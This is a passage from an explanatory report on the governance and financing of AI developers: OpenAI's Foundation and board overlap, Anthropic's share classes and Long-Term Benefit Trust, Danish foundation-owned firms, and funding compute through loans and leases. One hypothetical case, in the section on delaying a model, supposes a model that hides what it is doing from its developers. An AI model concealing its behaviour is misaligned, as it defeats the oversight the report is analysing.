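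OpenAI has said that it expects the first outcome, which makes its case for the exchange harder to defend. Its other arguments are better. A right to profits above a cap is worth less if the cap stops the company from raising the money it needs to earn them. The charity might also have waited decades to be paid. Taylor (2025), who chairs the board, said in *Built to benefit everyone* that the new structure gave the charity a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives". OpenAI adds that the warrant would give the charity more shares if the company did extraordinarily well, that it took independent financial advice, and that its directors approved the terms unanimously.

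In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the charity's assets, and the board rejected the offer. The stake the charity received eight months later was worth more, and the charity kept control of the board. But the bid is an imperfect comparison, because OpenAI's value had risen a good deal in between and Musk, who owns a rival AI company, had his own reasons for bidding.

The official reviews do not settle whether the terms were fair to the charity. Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. California relied on OpenAI's own information when it agreed not to object, including OpenAI's statement that the terms were fair or reasonable to the charity. Outsiders cannot calculate whether they were, because OpenAI has not disclosed the final caps or the size of the warrant.

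The warrant may also work against safety. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that it gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, since the Foundation gets the extra shares only if the share price rises tenfold. The ordinary shares have a similar effect, because a stake large enough to compensate the Foundation for its lost profits also gives it more to lose when its safety committee delays a release.

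### Whether overlapping boards can exercise control

At closing, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, including Altman, whom the Foundation is supposed to oversee. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. OpenAI agreed that within a year a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

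A parent organisation often puts its own people on a subsidiary's board. OpenAI has a practical reason to do so, because directors who attend the company's meetings know what it is planning, whereas a separate board might learn about a release too late to examine it. OpenAI says the overlap between the boards avoids fragmented governance and keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together.

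The difficulty arises when profit and the mission conflict. Suppose the Group's directors approve a profitable deal that harms the mission. The Foundation can replace them, but most of the people voting on their removal would be those same directors. Not For Private Gain argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint and remove them is effectively meaningless. It would then serve mostly to protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

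The attorneys general require yearly training for directors who serve on both boards, and the company's chief compliance officer helps provide it. Training may remind directors which duty applies, but it cannot give them an independent view of the company. Not For Private Gain also recommends independent staff for the safety committee. Such staff would probably do more than training, because part-time directors otherwise depend on the company to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

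### The Foundation's new wealth

At the end of 2025 the Foundation had $167 billion in assets, more than any other charity in the country, including Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot. Most of the increase from about $14 million a year earlier came from converting the charity's old rights into shares with a market price. Those rights were already valuable at the start of the year, so the charity's wealth grew by less than its recorded assets did.

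In 2025 the OpenAI Foundation awarded $41 million to more than 200 organisations, around 0.02% of its year-end assets. According to 金融界's Chinese-language report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026), the Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in the eight months to early December 2026 and had already paid out hundreds of millions. It has promised $25 billion for health research and for reducing the risks of AI, without a deadline.

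American private foundations must generally distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, but the Foundation is not legally classified as one. A 5% payout would require it to raise more than $8 billion a year, mostly by selling shares. Its grants therefore depend on how much good it thinks the money can do and how willing it is to reduce its stake in the company.

### Musk's lawsuit and the open inquiry

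Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying the charity to enrich themselves. He sought to remove Altman from the board, end the for-profit structure, and win damages that The Decoder (2026) put at $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his gifts had no conditions, and that the company had restructured because competing with Google DeepMind was expensive.

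On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, rejected Elon Musk's case against OpenAI after less than two hours of deliberation. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine jurors found he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable obligations and, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, did not need to consider whether Microsoft had helped it do so.

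Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected an appeal to be difficult, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The result removed an obstacle to a stock-market listing, but it did not establish that OpenAI's conversion was lawful.

The attorneys general can act independently of Musk's case. Bracy says that California's attorney general, replying to a public-records request, confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI. She does not say what it covers, so it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken the 2025 agreement. The coalition she belongs to has also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to delay a listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses the risks in its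 structure.

### Need for capital or rising value

The 2019 change is the clearest case of a nonprofit converting because it needed capital. OpenAI had raised roughly $135 million in gifts, had no popular product, and wanted to train models that would cost far more than it had raised. Its insiders had little to cash out. A gift of several billion dollars might have made the subsidiary unnecessary.

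By 2024 both explanations fit. OpenAI needed much more money than before, and investors wanted changes in exchange for it. With the company worth $157 billion, people who already owned a stake also stood to gain a lot from lifting the caps. Financial distress does not fit well, because investors were eager to buy into OpenAI even though it was losing money.

OpenAI dropped its proposal to end nonprofit control, completed the rest of the plan, and raised $122 billion five months later, so ending the charity's control was not necessary to raise money on that scale. Investors might have paid somewhat more if that control had ended. But ending it would also have freed management from a board that had already dismissed the chief executive once, which is a different motive from needing capital or wanting to cash out.

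Removing the caps is harder to classify. In *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) presented the recapitalisation as a way to raise the capital the mission required, and new investors would pay more for uncapped shares. But OpenAI could in principle have sold uncapped shares to new investors and kept the caps for existing holders. Lifting those caps too gave existing holders part of the profits that the charity would otherwise have received.

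Some of that was probably needed to get a deal. Microsoft's 2019 agreement limited how OpenAI could raise money, so OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, and Microsoft had no reason to give it without getting something in return. Employees had less formal power but had shown in 2023 that they could leave. Altman reportedly took no equity in the new company, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that insiders were cashing out, at least for him. But current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, a few weeks before the recapitalisation closed, and none of that money paid for compute.

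The planned listing could both raise money for OpenAI and let existing shareholders sell. When OpenAI filed its draft papers on 8 June 2026, it said some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). It was also working towards a tender offer, in which buyers typically buy shares from existing holders. Because the draft is confidential, outsiders do not yet know how many shares OpenAI plans to sell, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) noted. They also do not know how the proceeds would be divided between the company and insiders selling their own shares.

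## Companies that sell shares but leave control with a mission body

OpenAI's Foundation appoints the company's directors through special shares, and it would keep that power even if it sold its whole stake in the profits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no stake in the profits. In both companies, investors get the income and the right to resell their shares, while a mission body keeps the votes that decide who sits on the board. The company can therefore keep selling shares as long as people will buy them, without risking the mission body's board seats.

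Some companies do this by giving the mission body shares with extra votes. Suppose each of a foundation's shares has k votes and everybody else's has one. If the foundation owns a fraction x of all the shares, it has a majority when kx > 1 − x, which means

x > 1/(k + 1).

The Danish foundations keep control through shares with extra votes. If their shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, a foundation needs only about 9.1% of the company for a majority of the votes. Other companies issue a share that only elects directors, as Anthropic does for its Trust, so the holder needs no economic stake.

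A foundation with a large stake in the company has money to spend on its purpose and good reason to monitor the company's finances, but it loses money when the company delays a product. A trust with no stake loses nothing from a delay, but it also gains nothing from doing its job well and has no wealth of its own to help the company.

### What investors give up

Shareholders who think a company is badly run can usually vote against its directors, or hope that a buyer takes over the company and replaces them. A takeover also tends to pay shareholders well, because the buyer has to offer more than the market price. Investors in a company controlled by a mission body give up most of these advantages and accept that the people in charge may turn down profitable business.

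Investors may still buy shares without control if the profits look large enough. A small shareholder rarely decides a vote anyway. Some investors may also believe that directors protected from impatient shareholders make better decisions, or that caution will prevent an accident that would ruin the company.

An invented example shows how large the discount might be. Suppose a share in an AI developer is worth $100 for its expected profits, and there is a one-in-five chance that a buyer will pay $30 more for it. That chance is worth $6, so the share sells for $106. If investors expect a mission body to give up 5% of the profits and refuse every takeover, they will pay $95, a discount of about 10%. But suppose they also think that, without the mission body, the company would have a 5% chance of being wiped out by an accident. A share without the mission body is then worth $100.70, and the discount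 falls to about 6%.

Selling shares while leaving control with a mission body is a cheap way to raise capital. If the shares sell at a 10% discount, the company has to sell 11% more of them to raise the same sum. Anthropic sold about 8% of itself in November 2026. If its shares carried a 10% discount, it could have raised as much by selling about 7.2% at full price. Most of the cost falls on people who already own shares. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), so a 10% discount would cost each of them about $2.2 billion on paper.

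Nobody can observe the real discount, because there is no identical Anthropic without the structure. The shares sold at $83, above the advertised range of $70 to $78, but investors knew about the structure when the banks set that range, so it may already have included a discount. Alphabet's one-vote and no-vote shares usually trade within a few per cent of each other, but its founders control the company either way, so this shows only that investors put little value on votes that can't change the outcome.

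Companies with unequal votes find plenty of buyers for their shares. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. That does not prove that unequal votes help, because the most promising companies are in the best position to insist on them, and shares that start at a discount will also show high returns later.

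### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026 separates income from votes more thoroughly than most.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
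| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other three seats |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters only |

Anthropic's Class N shares carry no vote on general matters, whereas OpenAI's Class N shares carry control of the board. Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the offering and Google 13.4%, before a small dilution from the banks' extra shares, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Neither company can vote on general matters, but if they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, their Class N shares generally convert to Class A and gain a vote.

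The single Class F share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg notes that a co-founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the controlling vote. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80%. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. From then on, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, so any new group of shareholders will need longer to change the board.

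Outside investors had more power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post from early October, common shareholders elected two directors and holders of preferred shares, the kind venture investors usually buy, elected one. The founders' vote now decides all three seats. The Information reported in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* that Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change.

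The Trust has the right to fill four of the seven board seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. This left the Trust without a majority, with three directors on each side, and under the certificate then in force the chief executive could break a tie.

### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees have chosen their own successors since then. They serve one-year terms with no limit on renewal. Under the 2023 terms, trustees had to consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), which the company's outside lawyers wrote. Zinner reports that trustees now give the board's nominating committee advance notice.

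The Trust had four trustees at the listing. Neil Shah, who chairs the Trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. None is mainly known for work on AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. These may be the right people for a group whose main job is to pick directors, but they depend on others to explain why a particular model is dangerous.

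### How the Trust can lose its powers

The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the Trust. The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the company's directors could also agree on one, but only until the Trust gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a supermajority of shareholders could make a change alone, and the required majority was to grow over time. Morley and colleagues called this last route a failsafe for shareholders.

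loops found no such override in the certificate of incorporation that applied in early October 2026. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent, as well as a supermajority of several classes of shareholder. The post therefore inferred that any override had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing appears to have changed who can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can do so. His summary doesn't include the percentages required, which matter because an override that needs nearly all of the staff is far safer than one that needs half. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law at the University of Texas, discussed the structure in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026), which describes any change as very difficult because it requires substantial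 agreement from several parties.

If Mowshowitz is right, the change protects the Trust from outside investors who want more profit sooner, the people it was most obviously meant to resist. But it gives no protection if the company's own leaders and staff, whose work the Trust oversees, decide that the trustees are wrong.

According to KSL, if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's purpose, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

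### A decision to delay a model

Suppose Anthropic has a new model that would bring in $2 billion a month, and its safety researchers want three more months to investigate signs that the model hides what it is doing. The delay would cost $6 billion in revenue.

The executives decide first, and if they choose to wait, hardly anybody can stop them. Class A shareholders could protest, but the founders would outvote them. The shareholders could also sell their shares, or sue and probably lose. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders reserved the right to move more slowly for safety even if that hurt Anthropic competitively, according to Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026). They cited a model that Anthropic first held back because of its hacking abilities. However, Anthropic has dropped an earlier commitment to pause on its own.

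If the executives want to release the model at once, the board can overrule them or replace the chief executive, but only if the question reaches it. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a release. If the three directors chosen by the founders' vote favour release, the Trust's directors have a majority against it only if all four seats are filled and all four oppose it.

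If the board sides with the executives, the trustees cannot order the delay themselves, but they can dismiss their own directors and appoint more cautious ones. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. A Wall Street Journal article, translated in Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the Trust can block important decisions. It can do so only through the directors it chooses, and finding new ones takes longer than a release, which takes an afternoon.

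The trustees also have to know that there is a dispute. The 2023 terms let them request any information reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose, though the company could withhold some of it, for instance to protect customers' secrets. They also received advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would not obviously cover an ordinary product launch.

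The founders cannot remove the Trust's directors by an ordinary vote. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whose departure would frighten investors, and they could try to win over the staff and overrule the Trust. So the structure protects cautious executives from shareholders very well, but gives the public much less protection from incautious ones. OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself.

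### What public benefit status adds

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly permits directors to openly consider the interests of people other than shareholders. Directors of an ordinary company who turned down $6 billion for the sake of strangers might have to argue in court that the delay would eventually benefit shareholders.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) differs most from an ordinary company when somebody wants to buy it. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. A PBC's board could have weighed the public's interest against the price.

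Delaware law gives the public little help if directors ignore the public interest. A court will normally accept the directors' decision if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and chose something that some sensible person could approve. Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict. The company must report to shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, but by default it need not publish the report or have an outsider check it.

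Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a company as valuable as Anthropic they need just $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A foundation that wanted to hold Anthropic to its purpose could buy that much stock, sue, and then sell it. But most people with $2 million of Anthropic stock bought it to make money and have no reason to sue the company for favoring profit.

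By default, a Delaware PBC can also drop that status with the approval of its board and a majority of the voting shares. Until 2020, it needed two-thirds of the shares. A company's certificate of incorporation can require a larger majority, so it is the first place to check when assessing a PBC's promises.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly. She also worried that competition, including from open Chinese models that will answer almost anything, could lead American developers to reconsider their safeguards. Few listed companies offer a precedent. Other public benefit corporations on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic, and products like glasses are not expected to endanger the public.

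Anthropic's case is that safety and commercial success support each other. Morley and colleagues explain that the founders believed the company could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they wanted a structure that could bind it to its purpose and still earn profits for investors. Morley and colleagues also reported that Anthropic regarded the Trust as a modest experiment. Three years later the founders had added a controlling vote of their own, and the prospectus described them as ["distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission"]. That may be true of these seven people, but any founders would write the same, and the argument for a mission body was that people shouldn't have to rely on founders' assurances.

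### Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk

Mission bodies have controlled Danish companies for much longer. The brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science, and left it his brewery when he died in 1887. For most of the following century, the foundation had to own at least 51% of the company. In 2007 it changed its charter to require only a quarter of the shares, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. The foundation's stake fell to about 30%, but it kept roughly three-quarters of the votes.

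The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the maker of Ozempic in the same way, with a little over a quarter of the shares and about 77% of the votes. In October 2025, after the company had lost ground to its rival Eli Lilly, the foundation pressed for a rapid overhaul of the board. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of the company, replaced the departing chair. A mission body with secure votes can act quickly and against a sitting board's wishes. In this case it acted to restore the company's commercial position, which the foundation's grants depend on.

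Earlier studies found that foundation-owned companies were about as profitable as companies with ordinary owners. Economists had expected them to do badly, because nobody can take them over and the foundation's directors do not get rich if profits rise. To find out why they did not, Henry Hansmann and the Danish economist Steen Thomsen studied data from 2003 to 2008 on more than 100 such companies in Denmark. The companies did better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when fewer people sat on both boards. A foundation board that is separate from the managers can judge them by results, as a demanding outside owner would.

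This is awkward for OpenAI, where most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's Trust is more separate, since its trustees are not the company's directors. But the Danish foundations that stayed separate from their companies could judge them by profit, while Anthropic's trustees have to judge whether the company is serving humanity, which has no agreed measure.

Thomsen and other colleagues later found that foundation-owned companies also last longer. About 60% survived for at least 40 years, compared with about 10% of other Danish companies. Some of that gap must come from selection, because founders usually leave a company to a foundation after it has succeeded.

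### Shared purpose instead of shareholders

In a 2025 article, Hwang and Lund offer a different explanation of why such businesses can work. They argue that a shared purpose can replace monitoring by shareholders, who watch managers because managers might enrich themselves or take it easy. If the directors, managers and staff all want the same result, they need less watching, and colleagues who care about the purpose will notice when somebody neglects it.

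The theory helps explain organisations such as Civica, the nonprofit maker of generic drugs. Civica's purpose is narrow, and its staff can tell whether they are achieving it because a hospital either has the medicine or does not. The theory fits less well with Hansmann and Thomsen's result, because if shared purpose were enough, close ties between a foundation and its company should do no harm, and overlapping boards might even help.

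An AI developer's purpose is much broader. Two people who both want AI to benefit humanity may disagree about whether to release a particular model, and each may think the other is betraying the mission. A lack of shared purpose does not seem to have caused the dispute over Sam Altman's leadership of OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, voted to dismiss Altman and within days joined the staff who threatened to leave unless he returned.

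Agreement can also be dangerous. Kreps described "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley, where people sincerely believe that what they are doing is good for humanity. Such colleagues will catch a lazy or corrupt executive, but they are less likely to catch a mistake they all share, so someone outside the group has to. Shared purpose therefore looks like a reasonable substitute for the part of shareholder monitoring that keeps managers honest and hard-working, but a poor substitute for an independent check on risk.

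### Whether the Danish companies are a fair guide

Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk built up much of their wealth by reinvesting part of their profits over generations. A business that earns 20% a year and reinvests all of it doubles in just under four years. The cost of training frontier models has recently grown 3.5-fold a year, which means it doubles in less than seven months. A Danish foundation could wait for its company's profits to pay for expansion, but an AI developer that does the same will fall behind.

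It also matters when investors arrive. Carlsberg's foundation had controlled an established, profitable company for more than a century before it let its stake fall below half, so it could set terms for investors to accept or decline. OpenAI had to negotiate with Microsoft before it had a successful product, and Microsoft obtained limits on how OpenAI could raise money later. A founder who needs billions before making any profit has a weak bargaining position, and the mission body's powers are part of the negotiation.

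The Carlsberg share sale of 2008 shows that a foundation-owned company can raise a large sum quickly without the foundation losing control, and Anthropic's offering shows the same on a much larger scale. Investors will evidently accept control by a mission body if they want to invest in the company badly enough. The Danish record suggests that such control doesn't have to ruin a business. It is poor evidence on whether control can survive the early years, when a company badly needs capital, because samples of foundation-owned firms leave out the companies that lost it then. The Danish studies also measured profits and survival, not whether foundation-owned companies were more careful with other people's safety.

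### How split control fails

Even a mission body with enough votes to control a company cannot force suppliers to deliver chips. Zinner reports that Anthropic's commitments had reached roughly $900 billion in the final prospectus, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its suppliers are also its investors and sometimes its lenders. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, has offered to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of shares. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and deploys AMD's chips.

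None of these companies can vote against the Trust. But contracts like AMD's release money when expansion goes to plan, and rent is due whether or not a model is on sale. Trustees who wanted a long delay would have to consider how it would affect next month's payments. Zinner rightly adds that the fact that suppliers have such rights does not show that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

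Employees are another possible weakness, because many are paid partly in shares. If the founders need the staff's support to overrule the Trust, the staff are a check on the founders, and many may have joined Anthropic because they care about safety. But their vote would also affect their own savings. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, its employees were about to sell shares at a high price, and nearly all of them took his side. Anthropic's employees would face the same choice if the Trust delayed a valuable model.

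Trustees can also grow close to the people they oversee. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to Kahn's *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026). Nothing suggests that he did anything wrong as a trustee. But Anthropic designed the Trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and a trustee who might later want a senior job there has such an interest. A rule that former trustees must wait several years before joining the company would remove that interest.

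Anthropic's founders chose the first trustees, and the company also has a role in later appointments. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Trustees notify this committee before they appoint a new trustee. Frazier called the choice of five trustees ["a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals"].

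OpenAI has a similar problem. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that Foundation directors who also sit on the company's board find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits. In September 2026 the Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board. He attends the company's board meetings without a vote. He and Zico Kolter are now the two directors who serve only the Foundation.

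A mission body's powers can also be too narrow. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect the brand's social mission, but kept control of the money and the power to appoint the chief executive. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business over the board's objections, and the board could only sue. Anthropic's Trust is much better placed, because it chooses directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

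Amendment clauses can undo the other provisions that give a mission body control. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that shareholders could change the Trust so easily that its votes meant little. Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's model to OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could end the Trust. Some way to amend the Trust is sensible, because trustees can become incompetent or corrupt and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries to sue them. Under the 2023 terms, only the company and large, long-standing groups of its shareholders had a stated right to enforce the Trust.

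An override held by a court or public official would deal with bad trustees without letting the company's insiders escape oversight. OpenAI's arrangement comes closer to this, since its Foundation must notify California before it gives up any important power. But officials can still agree to relax the restrictions. One critic told Fortune he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their agreement should its structure make it hard to go public at a good price.

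## Paying for compute without selling shares

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell shares and rely on a mission body to limit what the shareholders can do. A developer could avoid shareholders by raising money from donors, a rich owner, customers, lenders or governments, or by using computing that companies donate. Each of these sources has supported some AI research, but funders usually want something in return.

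### Gifts and wealthy owners

Ai2 is the best example of an AI laboratory funded by donations. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, show contributions of $203.7 million in 2024, or 99% of its revenue. That is more than the roughly $135 million OpenAI raised from donors in total. Ai2's spending rose from $43.6 million in 2021 to $145.4 million in 2024, growing about 50% a year. Few charities grow that fast, but the cost of training frontier models has been growing 3.5-fold a year.

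Donors get no profits and usually no votes, but they can decide what their next gift is for. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Paul Allen provided for before his death. People with knowledge of the matter told GeekWire that the fund was moving from supporting Ai2's whole budget to judging separate proposals, and that it would probably favour practical uses of AI over building general models. A spokesperson for the fund said that Ai2's work and mission remained the same. Even if the fund paid out 5% of its assets each year and gave it all to Ai2, Ai2 would get $155 million a year, about what it already spends.

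A wealthy owner may be willing to put in more money than a donor would, because the owner keeps the company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek began this way in 2023. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his fortune from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades with computer models, and High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. DeepSeek let anyone download its models. It put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. For three years, DeepSeek was the best evidence that a laboratory could get close to the frontier without outside investors.

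DeepSeek now sells shares too. Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reported that it raised more than $7 billion in June 2026. Liang put in a controlling share himself, and the main outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that leading the round kept Liang in control and that he repeatedly told investors he was still committed to building artificial general intelligence. A second round followed, and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported that November's registration records listed the state-owned phone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors.

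Liang's fortune let DeepSeek put off selling shares and helped him keep control when it did. But DeepSeek was never a nonprofit, so the public has only Liang's character to rely on, and he could change his mind or sell.

Much larger gifts may be on the way. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Anthropic now spends roughly that much on compute each year, though the donors will have many causes besides nonprofit AI developers. Berger's projection assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and OpenAI has not yet done so. The fortunes are also largely shares in AI companies, so the gifts would shrink if those shares fell.

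### Sales

By August 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of $105 billion a year, far more than any donor or government has given an AI laboratory. Customers get a product and have no claim on the surplus, so a nonprofit could in principle also pay for its computing with sales revenue.

Ai2 sells very little. Its best-known commercial success is Xnor.ai, a spinoff that Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, according to GeekWire. A charity that wanted to sell on a large scale would probably use a wholly owned taxable company, because American charities can lose their tax exemption if they operate mainly like ordinary businesses. The Mozilla Foundation, for example, owns the taxable company that makes the Firefox browser. Most of that company's revenue comes from Google, which pays to be Firefox's default search engine and also makes a competing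 browser.

The main difficulty with relying on sales is that the revenue arrives after the developer has paid for the model. Donors also tend to give less as other income rises. A nonprofit that pays its staff and suppliers from subscriptions has a reason to release models on time, even without shareholders pressing for it.

### Loans, bonds and leases

Suppose a nonprofit borrows $10 billion at 6% to buy chips that will last five years, and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments. For a loan of P at interest rate i over n years, each instalment is

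P × i / [1 − (1 + i)^−n],

which comes to about $2.37 billion a year. The nonprofit also has to pay for electricity, buildings and staff. If half of each dollar of sales is left after those costs, it needs sales of about $4.75 billion a year, roughly half of Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of 2025. And $10 billion would pay for less than a third of the Indiana data centre that Anthropic uses.

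A lender would also ask how much it could sell the chips for if the nonprofit stopped paying. If second-hand prices fell as fast as new chips improve, by a factor of 1.49 a year, the nonprofit would owe more than the chips were worth until the final year of the loan. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| End of year | Still owed | Resale value of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
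| 3 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.4 |

A lender who wanted the chips to be worth at least as much as the remaining debt at the end of every year would lend just under $7 billion, and the nonprofit would have to pay the other $3 billion from gifts or surplus. Used chips can keep more of their value than this when chips are scarce, but a cautious lender would not count on it.

American charities can often borrow more cheaply than companies. A state or local authority issues bonds on the charity's behalf, and lenders accept a lower rate because they pay no federal income tax on the interest. Universities and hospitals have raised many billions of dollars this way, mainly for buildings. No AI laboratory seems to have used these bonds to buy frontier-scale compute.

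The tax break does little for chips because they wear out quickly. If it cut the interest rate from 6% to 4%, the yearly payment on the $10 billion loan would fall from $2.37 billion to $2.25 billion, a saving of about 5%. On a building financed over 30 years, the same cut would save about 20%. The charity or a government also has to own whatever the bonds pay for, so the bonds cannot cover rented chips. No more than 5% of the money may go towards private business use, which can include research for corporate sponsors and sales unrelated to the charity's purpose.

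A developer can lease chips instead of buying them. Typically, a separate company raises money, buys the chips and rents them to the developer for several years. In October 2025, press reports described a $20 billion plan of this kind for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, with up to $12.5 billion in loans and $7.5 billion from investors in the leasing company. A nonprofit could rent on similar terms without selling shares of its own. But the leasing company's shareholders would still bear the first losses, and they would want the rent to compensate them for that risk.

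Anthropic's leases and computing contracts show how much compute a developer can rent. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The companies' first agreement that month gave Anthropic the use of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*.

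Either side can end the $45 billion contract with 90 days' notice. A renter on these terms needs to be sure of about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion, so such a contract is closer to a nonprofit's reach than the total suggests. But SpaceX, the landlord, can give notice too, and it develops AI models of its own. According to its securities filing, quoted in Willison (2026), it was training one of them, Grok 5, at one of the two sites where Anthropic rents computing.

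### Free and discounted computing

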